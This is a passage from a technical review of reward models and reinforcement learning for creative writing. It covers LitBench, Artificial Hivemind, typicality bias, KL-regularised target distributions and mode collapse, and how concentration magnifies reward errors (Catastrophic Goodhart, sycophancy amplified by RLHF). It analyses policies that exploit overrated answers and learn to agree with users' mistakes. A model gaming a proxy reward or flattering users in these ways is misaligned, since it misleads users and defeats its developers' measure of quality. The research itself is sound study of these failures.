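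*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from Reddit, where users of the r/WritingPrompts forum post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as the better. It includes only stories with at least 10 votes and pairs with a clear difference in votes. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the winner must also be the newer of the two. The longer story won 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

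Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs, while small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%, as did a generative model that output only its choice. Training the generative model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%. In *Rewarding Creativity*, however, a critic that reasoned beat a Bradley-Terry model by 14 points, so it remains unclear whether reasoning helps in judging fiction.

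Adding more data with the same bias doesn't cure it, as the Reddit data also show. The researchers trained a small reward model on 1.03 million pairs without balancing them for length. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Training on more than twenty times as many pairs had only strengthened the bias.

The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell sharply on new stories. OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest in each set. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41% of the time, although stories from opposite ends of the ranking should have been easy to tell apart. One likely cause is that the reward model was trained on stories by people, so machine-written text was unfamiliar.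 The machine-written stories may also have differed less in quality, and the crowd workers may not share the tastes of Reddit users, who are disproportionately male and educated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

### One score for divided tastes

When readers disagree, a single score can't show how they are divided. Suppose 60% of readers always choose a ghost story over a rescue story, and the other 40% always choose the rescue story. A Bradley-Terry reward model matches these vote shares exactly by scoring the ghost story 0.41 points higher. It would give the same lead if every reader found the two stories nearly equal and chose the ghost story six times in ten. A policy that writes only ghost stories would fail 40% of readers every time in the first case, but wouldn't fail anyone by much in the second.

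To study such disagreement, researchers need many opinions about the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. For each of 50 queries, they had people rate 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compare 10 pairs of answers. Twenty-five people judged each answer and each pair, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

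The researchers then compared the average human judgments with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four language-model judges and 56 ordinary language models. An ordinary model's score for an answer was the probability it assigned to that answer. For all three groups, the correlation with human judgments was lower among answers of similar quality, and also among answers that annotators disagreed about. The researchers describe the models as less well calibrated in these cases, though they measured correlation, not calibration.

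The correlation drops partly because removing the best and worst answers leaves smaller differences in quality, so the same amount of error lowers it more. The subsets of ratings with the most disagreement were also small, with 15 to 120 of the 750 rated answers. The drop therefore doesn't show that reward models make larger errors on divisive answers, but it does show that when a policy's answers are all about equally good, differences in their scores poorly predict which ones people prefer.

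*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of the case for it:

- **Two clusters of metaphors.** Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of answers used the river, and the rest were spread over many other images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.
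- **The baseline for similarity.** Jiang and colleagues treated answers as highly similar if a numerical measure of shared meaning exceeded 0.8, and noted that answers to unrelated prompts score only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.
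- **The need to change training.** Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers should address sameness during training, after a sampling method meant to increase variety had failed to remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt made answers more varied on the same kind of measure, though they didn't test whether quality held up or find a clear increase in the number of distinct ideas.

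*Artificial Hivemind* is worded differently across versions, and a milder version describes two "visually prominent regions" and presents training as one part of a broader approach. The reanalysis does not examine the finding about reward models, so that finding must be judged on its own evidence. The answers are still concentrated in the reanalysis, since the river accounts for an even larger share of them than the original description implied.

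### A preference for the familiar

Human preferences may contribute to this sameness. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and explain with established findings from cognitive psychology. They report finding this bias in preference datasets and argue that it is a central cause of the loss of variety after training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their evidence as showing that annotators tend to choose the answer to which an untuned language model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

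A simple way to write such a bias is to add a term to the true quality q:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the reference model and α is the strength of the bias. If α were 0.5, a story that the reference model was 100 times as likely to write as another would receive 2.3 extra points. Training on this reward would favour the more common of two equally good stories, even if the optimiser had no tendency of its own to concentrate probability on a few outputs. A reward model that reproduced the annotators' choices perfectly would have the same bias, so a larger model or more comparisons from the same annotators would not remove it.

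Whether a preference for conventional stories counts as an error depends on what the reward is for. A reader comparing two stories may sincerely prefer the more conventional one, but that choice doesn't show how the reader would feel about getting the same kind of story every time. Comparing two answers doesn't measure how varied a policy's outputs are overall.

The evidence for typicality bias in fiction is mixed. The apparent bias towards machine-written stories in *StoryAlign* is consistent with it, since language models usually assign higher probability to their own kind of prose than to human prose. But *LitBench* reports that, in 50 pairs the researchers read from its Reddit data, the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losing stories felt dry. People who read a fiction forum by choice may reward surprise more than annotators paid to judge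 chatbot answers do. If so, the choice of annotators partly determines how strongly a reward model pushes a policy towards conventional stories.

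## Why reward maximisation settles on few answers

Reinforcement learning can narrow a policy's output even when the reward model does not prefer conventional stories. This happens partly because the policy that maximises the usual objective often has little variety, and partly because training can narrow a policy further than the objective requires. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

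### The target distribution

The usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, can be written as a single average over answers y sampled from the policy. With the prompt left out of the notation, and π₀ again standing for the reference model, it is

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β · (log π(y) − log π₀(y)) ]

Taking −β outside the average gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y) − log( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The product π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't generally add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z, turns it into one:

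G(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of G, the objective is

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ G) + β · log Z

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and π equals G. G is therefore the target distribution, which perfect optimisation would produce. The derivation predates the current debate, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use it in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to examine whether the target itself has any variety.

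Suppose the reference model is asked for a lighthouse story and writes a ghost story 60% of the time, a rescue story 30% and a story told as a ship's log 10%. The reward model scores every ghost story 2 and every other story 3. The table shows the target distribution for three values of β.

| | Ghost story (score 2) | Rescue story (score 3) | Ship's log (score 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
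| Target, β = 10 | 57.6% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| Target, β = 1 | 35.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.007% | 75.0% | 25.0% |

As β falls, the ghost stories almost disappear, though they scored only one point lower. Rescue stories remain three times as common as ship's logs.

The KL penalty prevents mode collapse only if collapse means that an answer's probability falls to exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty does prevent collapse, because the exponential is never zero and the target therefore gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. But with β at 0.1, a user would have to request about 15,000 lighthouse stories to expect one ghost story.

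### The odds between two answers

Comparing two answers removes Z, which is the same for both:

log( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

The odds between two answers therefore depend only on their odds in the reference model, the gap between their rewards, and β. GX-Chen and colleagues work out what this implies when the reference probabilities are equal, when the rewards are equal, and when both differ.

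If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer are exp(reward gap / β). For a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds are e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. At a β of 0.04, the same gap gives odds of about 12 to 1.

For a Bradley-Terry reward model, a gap of 0.1 means annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, the target reproduces the annotators' odds exactly. If 60% of annotators choose a ghost story over a rescue story, the target contains the two in a ratio of 60 to 40. With β at 0.04, those odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 25,000 to 1, so a policy that matches the target almost always produces the ghost story rather than the rescue story.

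Some developers add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. If η is the coefficient of the bonus, the target becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y) / (β+η) )

The bonus makes the reference model's preferences less pronounced and weakens the effect of reward gaps, but the effect is still exponential.

When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Lowering β can make wrong answers rarer, but it can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

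Binary and graded rewards therefore concentrate probability differently. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) proves that as β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out. The correct answers keep their original proportions. Graded scores rarely tie, so the target instead approaches a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer. A rubric with a few yes-or-no criteria falls in between, because many stories can meet the same criteria and get the same score.

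A bias towards familiar text makes graded rewards concentrate probability even more. If the reward includes the typicality term α · log π₀(y), the target odds between two equally good stories are the reference odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, odds of 3 to 1 become 729 to 1.

When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, β determines which answer is more common. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, one mode earns 0.75 and another earns 1.0, but the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to produce the lower-scoring one. The two are equally common in the target when

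β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂)) = 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.132

where y₁ is the lower-scoring answer. At a β of 0.15, the lower-scoring answer is still about 1.3 times as common as the other. At 0.10, the higher-scoring answer is 1.8 times as common, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as common. Each pair of answers has its own crossover point, so a developer can't choose one β that balances them all.

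### The dispute over reverse KL

Many papers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising J means minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ G), which averages over the policy's own answers. The forward divergence, KL(G ‖ π), averages over answers drawn from the target G.

The standard textbook example fits a single bell curve to a target distribution with two separate humps. Reverse KL heavily penalises the curve for having probability where the target has almost none, so the best fit covers one hump and leaves out the other. This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking". Forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" because it heavily penalises the curve for having little probability where the target has a lot, so the best fit stretches over both humps and the gap between them.

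*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites the textbook author Kevin Murphy for this behaviour and argues that GRPO and related methods are prone to collapse because they minimise reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also cite Murphy, but to point out that the illustration depends on the fitted distribution being too simple to match the target, as a bell curve is when the target has two humps. In their simulation, a more flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, matched both humps under either divergence. They argue that language models are similarly flexible, and that policies lose variety mainly because the target distribution has little variety itself.

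Kruszewski and colleagues argue the reverse. In their view the target is sound, since with a binary reward it keeps every correct answer, and answers are lost because training uses reverse KL to approximate it with a model that can't match it exactly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They kept the filtered reference model as the target and varied the divergence from forward to reverse KL. Training near the forward end produced models that could prove more of the test theorems within 256 attempts, while training near the reverse end made a single attempt more likely to succeed. Since the target was the same, the divergence evidently matters. But it affects both the best approximation a limited model can reach and the route training takes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

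Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also identify reverse KL as a primary cause of lost diversity, but they mean the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird benchmark, and used Spider to test the models on different databases. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

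| Training | Bird | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL penalty (DPH-RL) | 71.6% | 85.7% |

On Bird, the reverse KL penalty preserved as much coverage as the forward KL penalty and more than no penalty, which would be surprising if reverse KL were the main cause of the loss of coverage. The results on unrelated mathematics problems fit that claim better. The average over six tests, again with several attempts per problem, was 60.4% for the starting model, 61.0% with forward KL, 52.4% with no penalty and 48.5% with reverse KL. But DPH-RL applied its penalty only to problems the starting model already solved reliably, and it used that model's correct answers. Its advantage may come as much from rehearsing those answers as from the direction of the divergence.

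Replacing the penalty with forward KL also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new one:

G_fwd(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At a β of 0.001, this target favours the first answer by about 200 to 1, compared with 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse KL penalty. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that both penalties tend to concentrate the target on one high-reward region under common settings. Both do so here, but a user who asked a few hundred times would probably see the second answer under the forward penalty and would never see it under the reverse one.

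### Comparing a trained policy with its target

Researchers can test the two accounts against each other when they can calculate the target, G. If a concentrated target is the whole problem, a fully trained policy should be about as concentrated as G, and a more varied target should restore variety without changing the divergence. If the problem is the way training approximates the target, the policy should end up more concentrated than G.

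In a small experiment that allows a rough comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. They gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. The model favoured 1 before training. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps the starting model's odds between them. Yet in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1.

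These policies were more concentrated than their target, unless the starting model almost never answered 2. The target also can't explain why some runs settled on 2, which the starting model was less likely to answer. But the target clearly has some influence, because many runs produced a nearly even mix after GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards to make the target even.

The formula for J suggests how a policy can miss half of its target. Suppose G is split evenly between two modes. A policy that drops one of them and otherwise matches G has a KL divergence of log 2, so its objective is only 0.69β below the maximum. At a β of 0.001, that is 0.0007 points of reward, which the policy could recover by raising the share of correctly formatted answers by 0.07 percentage points. With a difference this small, random variation between samples can easily decide which mode survives. Kruszewski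 and colleagues make the related point that as β shrinks, the reward dominates the gradient and little remains to protect diversity.

Kruszewski and colleagues also propose an experiment, left for future work, to separate the effect of the training path from the limits of the model. Training would start with a divergence near forward KL and gradually move towards reverse KL. If the final policy covered more solutions than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the path would matter. Otherwise, the main constraint would be the best approximation the model can reach under reverse KL.

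### Training without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the objective has no unique solution when several answers tie for the highest reward. Any policy that gives only those answers, in any proportions, is optimal, so the final mix depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable number called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

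d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage over the policy's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability because the policy samples common outcomes more often, and so reinforces them more often. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one therefore pulls ahead.

Suppose a policy writes one good story 30% of the time, another good story 20% of the time and a bad story the rest of the time. Each good story gets a reward of 1 and the bad one gets 0. The odds of the first good story over the second start at 1.5 to 1. Under the equation above, they reach about 4.8 to 1 by the time 99% of the policy's stories are good, and 38 to 1 at 99.99%. Both good stories always get the same reward, but training keeps widening the gap between them as long as the policy still sometimes writes the bad one.

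The same effect can delay the discovery of better answers. A common story with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 1 contributes 0.5 to the equation, while a rare story with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 3 contributes only 0.03. The common story gains probability at first, even though the rare one is better.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem on collapse covers plain gradient ascent on separate logits, with expected reward as the only objective. Their claim that collapse is inevitable, regardless of the optimisation algorithm or KL regularisation, goes further than their theorem. Adding a KL penalty gives the objective a unique solution, G, which preserves the reference odds between equally good answers. If every possible outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the average update is zero too. Real training also clips updates and uses weights that affect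 many answers at once.

Their proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes receive, and the odds now change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ) · Σ rₖ

If two outcomes have equal positive rewards, the final term pulls their probabilities together. If no reward is negative, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Four lighthouse stories with rewards of 9, 3, 3 and 1 would end up with probabilities of about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%.

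Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in a GRPO group, with a lower limit to prevent extreme rewards. They tested the method with Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark where researchers can list every valid answer to each problem. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained models found. All the runs included a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
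|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The 43.9% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and lower limit. The worst was 17.6%, still slightly above ordinary GRPO.

Stories pose two problems for this method. Sampled stories almost never match word for word, so in a group of four each would count as a separate outcome with an estimated probability of a quarter. The correction would multiply every reward by the same factor of four and so have no effect. A developer would need a way to decide which stories are versions of the same one.

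The other problem is that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so how strongly the policy favoured the best story would depend on an arbitrary constant. For example, adding 100 to each of the four lighthouse stories' scores would change their final probabilities to about 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%.

### How much variety training removes

Measuring collapse requires a rule for when two answers count as different. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid subjective judgments by using problems where a program can identify both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. Their benchmark, ModeBench, covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra and planning with a limited set of ingredients. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, their measure of diversity is

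1 − Σ q_c²

This is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. It is 0 if all correct answers use the same solution and ½ if they are split evenly between two. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, it doesn't rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of five kinds of problem, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way. The rewards were binary and didn't favour one correct solution over another, so the researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the training process.

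Rare solutions are hard to recover because the policy seldom samples them. In a group of 16 answers, a solution with a probability of 1% appears about 15% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears less than 2% of the time. Storing one example of each solution the model found and continuing to train on all of them equally improved accuracy and diversity on average, which supports this explanation. A KL penalty also helped, but in tests with a smaller model, a larger penalty coefficient β preserved more diversity while lowering the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts.

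The researchers also tested seven commercially hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average, the models' correct answers were as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among only 1.17 to 1.47 solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 correct answers to 128 difficult graph-colouring problems, eight for each, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. If it had been equally likely to choose any valid colouring, about 19% of pairs would have matched. These results can't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning, because the researchers had no earlier versions of the models to compare.

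Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the diversity of several models after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning narrowed the Instruct models further, but it made the Think models, which had lost much of their variety in earlier stages, more varied on most tasks. The RL-Zero models, which skipped those earlier stages, kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity. They kept almost all of it when writing stories, but their training didn't reward creative writing, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training on a story reward.

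GX-Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the variety of their wording increased. With graded rewards and a small β, the target would have had almost no variety, so these policies were probably still far from it after three passes through the prompts. Longer training could have reduced their variety much more.

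## How concentration magnifies reward errors

A policy that concentrates on the answers its reward model scores highest would lose variety but not quality if the reward model were always right. When some scores are too high, concentration can also reduce quality by moving the policy towards the overrated answers.

### The error tilt

Write an answer's score as its true quality plus an error:

r(y) = q(y) + e(y)

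The target distribution then becomes

G(y) = π₀(y) · exp(q(y)/β) · exp(e(y)/β) / Z

Error and quality enter the formula in the same way, so lowering β strengthens the effect of both. An error shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out, so only differences in error matter. Suppose two lighthouse stories are equally good but one scores half a point too high. At a β of 0.1, that half point multiplies the target odds of that story over the other by about 148.

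Lowering β therefore doesn't always raise average quality. The rate at which average quality changes as 1/β increases is

d E[q] / d(1/β) = Cov(q, r) = Var(q) + Cov(q, e)

with all of these averages taken over answers from the current target. While the target still contains answers of very different quality, Var(q) is large and a lower β usually helps. Once the target has lost most of its weak answers, Var(q) is small. If the reward model overrates the worse of the remaining answers, Cov(q, e) is negative and can make average quality fall.

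### An example with four answers

Suppose the reference model can give four answers to a request for a story. A and B are good, C rambles in a style that the reward model overrates, and D is ordinary.

| Answer | Reference probability | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B (good) | 0.049 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C (flawed) | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
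| D (ordinary) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a β of 0.1, each response's target probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/0.1). Dividing all four products by e¹⁰ keeps the numbers small without changing their proportions. A and B then have weights of 0.05 and 0.049, C has 0.001 × e¹ = 0.0027, and D has 0.9 × e⁻⁵ = 0.0061. The weights sum to 0.1078, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table below. The other columns are calculated the same way.

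| | Reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 46.4% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| B | 4.9% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.1% | 2.5% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| D | 90.0% | 5.6% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Average proxy score | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Average true quality | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

As β falls to 0.1, the target mostly replaces D with A and B, so the proxy score and true quality rise together. True quality peaks at about 0.97 when β is near 0.075. As β falls further, the only large gain left in proxy score comes from replacing good stories with C, which scores 0.1 higher. Below a β of about 0.021, the target has lower true quality than the untrained model, although its proxy score is nearly twice as high.

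The KL penalty does little to stop this. A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.9, from the reference model. At a β of 0.01, that is a penalty of only 0.07 points of reward. The penalty depends on the logarithm of C's reference probability, so even extreme rarity gives limited protection. C becomes more common than A and B combined once β falls to 0.022. If C were a thousand times rarer, this would still happen at 0.0087.

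Rarity matters more in actual training, because training can't reinforce an answer the policy never samples. C would appear in only about 6% of groups of 64 answers at its reference probability. If it were a thousand times rarer, a run with 10,000 such groups would have about an even chance of sampling it at all.

### What a test on ordinary answers misses

The reward model in this example would do very well in an ordinary test, because its scores correlate at 0.98 with true quality over answers from the reference model. A developer who checked 100 of those answers would have about a 90% chance of not seeing C.

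Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a general version of this problem. In their model, the policy can give one good output or any of K bad ones. The bad outputs have a small combined probability ε under the reference model, and the reward model scores them γ higher than the good one. They make up more than half of the target once

β < γ / log((1 − ε)/ε)

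Suppose a reward model scores one good output correctly but scores a group of bad outputs γ = 0.1 higher, and the reference model produces those bad outputs with probability ε = 0.001. If training maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the optimal policy produces bad outputs more than half the time when β is below about 0.0145. If the bad outputs are truly one point worse than the good one, the reward model's mean squared error on reference samples is only 0.0012.

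Checking more samples from the reference model is an inefficient remedy. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs and β is 0.01. By their theorem, even after experts label 70,000 reference samples and correct the scores of the sampled outputs, there is a 95% probability that bad outputs still make up at least 72% of the target. About 1,500 labels are enough if the samples come from a distribution designed to cover the outputs that training might favour. Both label counts depend on the assumption that a label corrects only the output it belongs to. A reward model that generalised from its corrections to other outputs might need far fewer labels.

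Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a more general bound. They compare a policy trained on the reward model with one trained on true quality, and measure how much the first falls short in true quality minus the KL penalty:

shortfall ≤ (1/(2β)) · M · Var(q − r)

The variance is taken over the answers that experts have labelled. M is the largest factor by which any answer is more common in the target than in the labelled sample, whether the target uses the reward model, true quality or a mixture of the two. In the four-answer example, if the labelled answers are sampled from the reference model, the variance is 0.0008. But at a β of 0.01, M is nearly 1,000 because the probability of C rises from 0.1% to 99.6%. The bound then allows a shortfall of about 40 points. The actual shortfall is 0.84, so the bound is loose, but it shows how a large loss is possible even when the average error is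 tiny.

Whether optimisation makes a trait more or less common can depend on how strong the optimisation is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example in which every answer with some trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, earns a reward of 1. Answers without the trait usually earn 0 but occasionally earn a larger reward R. Suppose R is 2 and these answers earn it 1% of the time. At a β above about 0.22, the target makes the trait more common than in the reference model. Below that value, where optimisation is stronger, the rare rewards of 2 dominate and the trait becomes less common. A short or cautious training run may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of stronger optimisation.

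### When the tail of the error matters

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can protect a policy from errors in the reward. The results depend on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error larger than t shrinks as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with positive a, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

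Suppose errors have a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. The reference model then gives an answer with an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A policy that gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has an average score about 150 points higher at a KL divergence of only about 0.003 from the reference. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same policy would gain about 100 points at a KL divergence of about 100.

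Kwa and colleagues consider scores that have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. They prove that for any score, however high, and any KL divergence from the starting model, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart" when the score rises without limit but true quality ends up no higher than the starting model's.

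When errors are light-tailed, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality is also light-tailed, is independent of error, and has no upper limit. For example, if quality and error follow normal distributions with the same variance, half of every gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues find a similar difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, under slightly stronger assumptions, when a system picks answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error brings the average quality of the selected answers back to the overall average.

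The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to keep the divergence near a chosen value. A bounded reward, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, prevents this particular failure.

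Top scores can be rare even when rewards are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper about choosing among sampled answers at inference time, measures for each prompt how densely the reference model's answers cluster near the maximum score. It warns that rare, extreme scores can dominate the selection.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text were approximately normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

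They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors. The tests also measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and none of the text was a full-length story.

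A different penalty could limit the damage if a reward did have heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergence rises much more sharply when a very rare answer becomes more common. For the policy that gives a wildly overrated answer once in 10,000 attempts, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 23, compared with a KL divergence of 0.003. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to a gold evaluator than a KL penalty did. But the penalty applies to every rare answer, so it also holds back excellent ones.

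### Errors that depend on quality

True quality collapses in the four-answer example even though the errors have no heavy tail, since the largest is 0.9. It collapses because the only overrated answer is also the worst, so error and quality aren't independent. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the two are independent in practice. They think this dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

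When reward errors depend on an answer's true quality, they can limit how much selecting for high scores improves quality, even if the reward model doesn't favour bad answers on average. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 receive random errors that average 0 at every level of quality and have a standard deviation of 2, while all other answers are scored perfectly. Almost all answers with extremely high scores come from that middle range and have large positive errors. As the threshold for selection rises, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because better answers within the range need smaller errors to reach the threshold. If the errors had been independent of quality, the average would have kept rising.

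Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives a formula that helps explain this. He treats the reward as a mixture of true quality q and a spurious feature s that doesn't make an answer better:

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

Here α measures how well the reward matches true quality. In the target, the probability of each level of quality is multiplied by exp(αq/β) and by an extra factor,

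m(q) = E[ exp((1 − α) · s / β) | q ]

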